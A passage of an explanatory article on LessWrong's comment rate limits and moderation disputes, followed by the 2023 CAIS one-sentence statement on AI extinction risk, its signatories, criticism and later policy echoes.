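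Ruby had some sympathy with the complaint about bans. On 20 April, Ruby suspected that some of the limits then in use amounted to 80 per cent of a ban but did not feel that way to the moderators, and wondered whether ten comments a week might be better than one a day, since a user could then use them all in one conversation. The later rules kept the daily caps. They also make it slow to recover from a run of poorly received comments, because the only way to replace the last 20 comments is to write 20 more. That takes almost three weeks at one comment a day, and about two months at one every three days. A user whose last 20 comments went back months found it absurd to get an automated message to slow down.

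### Strong votes, dissent and filler comments

A user called bhauth, whom the system had limited, responded with sardonic advice. Bhauth recommended strongly downvoting dumb comments under your posts instead of replying to them. Bhauth also advised against writing comments that nobody votes on, because they push your popular ones out of the last 20. For users already under a limit, bhauth suggested writing as many of these as possible, to push out the unpopular ones.

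The minimum number of downvoters was supposed to protect bhauth from a single opponent, but Raemon conceded that it did not work well. People who comment a lot get a few downvotes even when their comments are popular overall, so they have often met the minimum before any quarrel begins. One opponent with a strong vote can then push their recent karma below the threshold. Raemon suggested a separate button for voters who think a user should comment less, with only those votes counting towards the minimum. bhauth thought people would press it without looking at the user's history, and preferred to make strong votes weaker. Meanwhile, bhauth's own limit had disappeared, apparently because the complaint had received upvotes.

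Another user had waited seven days to comment and blamed one person's downvotes. A moderator replied that, as far as they could tell, more than one person had downvoted, but that such a harsh limit after a single exchange "seems quite bad to me". The moderator thought the automatic limits affected very few people, but had not checked, and accepted that even rare limits could discourage others from speaking.

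That matters most for people who disagree with the forum's majority. Raemon replied to them that LessWrong rewards good criticism. For a long time the most upvoted post on the site was a criticism by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, of the institute that Yudkowsky had founded. Raemon thought that people who complain about downvotes have usually argued badly or repeated old points. But he also said that weak comments usually gain a little karma if they agree with the consensus and lose some if they dissent. So even if he is right about the best posts, an ordinary dissenter will run into the limits sooner than an equally ordinary supporter.

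bhauth's trick with filler comments has a built-in ceiling. Twenty comments with no votes give a recent karma of 0, which lifts the harsher limits but still leaves anyone with less than 2,000 total karma at three comments a day. Raemon knew about the trick and said he would deal with it if it became a problem. He warned that moderators could set a stricter limit by hand for anyone they caught at it.

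### The dispute over bans in 2024 and later rules

On 4 April 2024 Monroe, by then under another limit, posted a list of restricted users and asked why the moderators were banning so many people. He had expected to find them silencing people who doubted the danger from AI, but he dropped that explanation after going through the users' comments, because many of the users were very worried about AI. His change of mind is useful evidence against political bias because he was a critic, though he had only a short list and was guessing at the reasons.

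The moderator kave explained that these limits came from an experiment. The software flagged people who had received about five downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma, on comments that already had a negative score. Kave and Habryka reviewed each case and limited the user in 60 per cent of them. Kave did not think the rule had "an amazing track record so far", and admitted that the team should probably have explained the limits to these users on the site. The rule gave established members more power than the automatic limits did, because only their downvotes counted.

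Habryka defended the decisions, writing that he judged people by their effect on the quality of discussion, not by how hard they tried. Years of giving individual feedback had convinced him that it seldom helped. He believed that he owed explanations to long-standing users but mostly not to new ones, and conceded that the team had given established users too little chance to argue back. When Monroe said that nobody had told him what was wrong, Habryka quoted the messages from April 2023, which show that Monroe had known for a year that the moderators were unhappy with him. But Monroe had also asked for an example from his recent comments, and the quoted messages were too old to include one.

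The moderators of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site that runs on the same software, have since replaced their own automatic limits with LessWrong's, partly because more new users were posting poor AI-generated text. A reader there objected to the strong votes again and proposed that a limit apply only when about two-thirds of all votes on a user are negative. Under that rule, a few strong downvotes could not outweigh a larger number of ordinary upvotes.

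AI-written submissions have also added to the work of screening newcomers on LessWrong, as have chatbots that advise people to post there. A rate limit cannot do much about a user who submits a single long AI-written essay. In a separate policy on AI writing, in place by March 2025, the team asks people who use AI assistance to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. A 1,000-word post therefore requires at least 20 minutes, which is as long as the moderators were spending on a whole day's submissions in 2023. The EA Forum instead runs posts through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, and labels those that appear to be largely AI-written. Authors can ask the moderators to review a label they think is wrong.

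## The one-sentence statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, Dan Hendrycks announced on LessWrong, in *Statement on AI Extinction*, that CAIS had published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

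Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, along with professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including Russia, India and Pakistan, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

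No leaders from Meta signed. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such warnings as "AI doomism". One LessWrong commenter considered Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, the most important missing name, because Ng had taught the commenter nearly everything they knew about machine learning. Ng and LeCun both thought talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. Elon Musk had signed the pause letter but not this statement, and some readers guessed that CAIS had not asked him because he was too controversial.

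### Why the text was so short

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in its preface to the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. In the strict sense, a fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If every researcher in a department privately fears that AI could kill everyone but expects the others to laugh, nobody speaks, and each takes the silence as confirmation. A public list of names can end this, because each researcher sees who has signed and knows that the others have seen the list too.

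That works only if the list is impressive, and every added claim gives somebody a reason not to sign. A LessWrong commenter recalled an earlier petition asking the New York Times not to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's real name. Its organisers had avoided taking a position on the newspaper in general or on everything Alexander had written, and the commenter believed that more prominent people signed as a result. A news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation likewise said that CAIS's 22-word statement had been shortened to make it broadly acceptable. Under a later LessWrong post, *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a commenter guessed that CAIS had first asked leading researchers what they would sign and then revised the wording to suit them.

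The statement doesn't mention climate change, and some people dismissed it for that reason. Others thought the omission was wise. One supporter argued that in the United States, a comparison with climate change would have drawn attacks from the left for not caring enough about the climate and from the right for inventing another fake crisis.

The pause letter had asked for a specific act, so anyone who signed it was endorsing its exact terms. Goudarzi (2023) put its signatories at more than 1,000 in March. A person could think that AI might kill everyone and still refuse to sign, perhaps because less careful developers would catch up, or because, like Yudkowsky, they wanted a longer halt. Bengio and Russell signed both texts. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the statement, which asked nothing in particular of their companies. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*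 (Meyer, 2023) also contrasted the two texts.

### The thread on Hendrycks's announcement

One of the most enthusiastic commenters called the statement historic. The commenter wrote that some 350 prominent people had "come clean" at once and could not later deny having said that AI could cause extinction, and that anyone could now cite the list instead of relying on the names of Bill Gates, Musk and Stephen Hawking. The commenter later conceded in an edit that this "might not be true, or it might not stick", because signatories could still back out or play down what they had done.

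Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the statement and explained on his blog within days that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He said he had focused on the comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". His reading is hard to reconcile with the sentence, which calls for mitigating the risk of extinction. But Schneier's work requires careful reading, and if he could sign without noticing the word, other signatories may have done so too. The list therefore shows that these people were willing to sign the sentence, but it is weaker evidence of what each of them believed.

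Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing member of the forum, was more troubled than pleased. He asked whether it was "nuts" that such an obvious statement could ever have been outside the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. He reasoned that if people could not say this, they might also be unable to say other things that matter for building a superintelligence safely. His two candidates were that ageing and death from old age are bad and deserve a large coordinated effort, and that wrong answers to philosophical questions could lead to irreversible mistakes, such as fixing humanity's values too early.

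His worry assumes that people had kept quiet because the subject was taboo. Some had, but others, including Hinton, hadn't thought the danger was near.

A commenter who worked at OpenAI thought the philosophical problems could perhaps wait, since honest and capable AI systems might solve them easily. Wei Dai answered that AI might be much better at creating such problems than at solving them. He pointed out that humans had already failed to settle the ethics of nuclear weapons and farmed animals, and that asking smart, honest people had not been enough.

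Their exchange about ageing shows how much disagreement the sentence left out. Wei Dai thought some people opposed a delay because they hoped AI would save them from dying of old age. The OpenAI commenter replied with a calculation that counted only people now alive. If about 2 per cent of them die each year, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 2 percentage points. The commenter put that chance at 70 per cent, so such a reduction seemed easy to achieve.

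The calculation assumes that safe AI would end all deaths at once, which is the assumption least favourable to delay. The actual death rate is also under 1 per cent a year, so the case for delay is stronger than the commenter claimed. But it depends heavily on the initial estimate of the risk. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, had just put the risk at 2 per cent. At a death rate of 0.75 per cent, a year's delay would have to remove more than a third of that risk to break even. Wei Dai added that even someone who put the risk at 10 per cent might stay out of a coalition for delay, for fear that the delay would last much longer than planned.

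### Checking the signatures

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit complained that CAIS seemed to have published no new signatures since at least a day before the announcement. If he persuaded someone well known to sign, that person would look for their name and not find it. He had already heard from one person who found the signatories impressive but the organisation untrustworthy. He argued that many academics would find it more useful to learn who had signed at their own university than that Hinton had, because they were unlikely to end up working with Hinton.

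A volunteer replied on behalf of the organisers that new names had appeared since the launch. CAIS required signatories to confirm their work email addresses, and some had at first missed the message asking them to do so. Other submissions looked fake. The team was also deciding which people were notable enough to list, because it thought the statement would carry more authority if every name met a certain standard. The volunteer expected to publish all the noteworthy names within days, and the team added a notice about the delay to the form.

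The caution arose because the organisers of the pause letter had at first listed names without checking them, and LeCun's had appeared briefly before they removed it. But checking identities is separate from selecting for prominence. A list of eminent people reassures the public and journalists, while Kulveit wanted ordinary researchers to find each other, and a junior lecturer's name is as useful for that as a famous one. He thanked the volunteer, but still thought CAIS should have brought in more people to handle the first rush, since attention would soon drop.

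### Nuclear war and the meaning of extinction

Another commenter welcomed the statement as a necessary step but objected to its comparison of AI risk to nuclear war. The commenter argued that nuclear war would leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas extinction allows no second chance.

A reply called this splitting hairs. Not everyone treats extinction as uniquely bad, and someone who counts only people now alive could reasonably worry more about a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war than a 1 per cent chance of AI catastrophe. In a made-up example, a 5 per cent chance of a war that kills 2 billion people means 100 million expected deaths, while a 1 per cent chance of losing all 8 billion means 80 million. The objector answered that an endless future for humanity's descendants outweighs any such number of deaths.

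They also disagreed about whether survivors would recover. One side pointed out that people have used up the coal and oil near the surface. Early steam engines were so inefficient that they paid for themselves only at coal mines, where fuel needed no transport, so a second industrial revolution might be unable to start. The other side noted that humanity took only about 11,000 years to get from the stone temples of Göbekli Tepe to the present, and that the biosphere may last another billion years.

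The objection is stronger against the publicity than against the sentence. Signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without committing to a view on how likely or how bad each one is. CAIS's press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which makes a claim about the size of the risk that was not in the statement they signed.

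Commenters also disagreed about which dangers the statement should bring to mind. One reader had seen discussions of it that mentioned deepfakes, autonomous weapons, designer pathogens, biased algorithms and AI leaving people with nothing to do, but none that mentioned Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI kills people because it has other uses for their atoms. Someone replied that this was for the best, because several of the listed dangers could contribute to extinction if AI improved gradually. They argued that a hostile AI could release a pathogen without endangering itself, and would have a much easier time if armies had already handed over their weapons. A third commenter objected that "extinction from AI" does not mean deepfakes or bias, and that people should not replace what the signatories had said with something they found more believable.

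Both points hold up. Pathogens and weapons are plausible causes of extinction, while biased lending software is not, however much harm it does. But the statement doesn't show which cause a signatory feared, or how much. One reader suggested asking each signatory to rate the probability of specific risks, which would have been more informative. That autumn, the research group AI Impacts put similar questions to 2,778 AI researchers, though not to the signatories. Their median estimate of the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. A survey also captures the opinions of people who would have refused to sign.

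### Criticism from outside the forum

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the most common objection was that AI companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. A Telegraph columnist argued that heavy rules protect large companies because they can absorb the cost of complying, while the same cost can put a new entrant out of business. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30*, wrote that nobody was forcing Google and OpenAI to build dangerous AI, and that if they honestly believed in the threat they "could stop building it today".

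Supporters answered that most of the signatories were academics, with no AI company to protect. A critic replied that professors might also find a distant danger convenient, because they could sign the statement without changing anything about the harms their own work contributed to. That suspicion would be fair for some of them, but hardly for Hinton, given why he had left Google.

Merchant's argument is strongest against the company heads, but it overlooks that one of them could sincerely fear AI and still prefer to keep building, because stopping alone would not remove the threat if rivals continued. Someone who reasoned this way would normally ask governments to restrain every company at once, and the statement contained no such request. Its vagueness made Merchant's suspicion harder to answer. A LessWrong commenter thought that if the text had been blunter, critics would have had to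 decide whether the signatories were sincere or insane, instead of treating it as public relations.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded on the day of the announcement with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that the greatest risks from a technology have usually come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement were the people best placed to do that. They wanted more weight given to the harms AI was already causing, which governments could tackle without waiting to see whether runaway AI was possible.

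Soroush Pour, an AI entrepreneur, published a detailed rebuttal on 1 June and linked to it in the LessWrong thread. He used its title to answer yes to the question in theirs. CAIS had also tried to preempt the criticism in its press release, where it called it "crucial" to address the harms people were already suffering and quoted Hendrycks on "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment".

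Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether concern about existential risk from AI crowds out concern about its immediate harms. Their survey experiments, published in 2025, included more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. People who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't settle what happens in a ministry or a parliament, where staff and time are limited and work on one problem can displace work on another.

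### What followed

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023 and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it on 26 October in a speech announcing an AI Safety Institute. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk at that point.

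These quotations show that the statement reached heads of government and gave them a convenient way to cite expert opinion, but not that it changed policy. As Lazar and colleagues noted at the time, Downing Street had already invoked extinction risk and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Sunak had discussed "existential threats" with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement, and his government had announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit Sunak hosted. They acknowledged the potential for "catastrophic" harm from AI but did not mention extinction.

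The clearest early sign of a change was that no one laughed when the question of extinction risk came up at the White House, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, observed in *AI #14*. At a briefing in March, people had laughed when a reporter quoted Yudkowsky's TIME article. The statement was only one of several causes of this change, since GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation had all made news within the same three months.

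Supporters have claimed much more. One wrote soon after the launch that the world had probably become "a much safer place as a result". A signatory later commented on LessWrong that it was the most important statement on AI risk to date and had had a large and lasting effect. The signatory almost always shows the text and selected names when speaking to charities, business leaders or government officials. This is evidence of how advocates use the statement, but the signatory did not describe any decision that an official made because of it.

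In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute used the same form to make a stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The preface again refers to creating "common knowledge", this time of the people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The statement had 32,214 signatories when Zvi wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

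As with the pause letter, a stronger demand changed who would sign. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the letters differed in their signatories as well as their ideas. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign the call for a ban. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that again warned that powerful AI could endanger humanity, but called the idea of stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, untenable.
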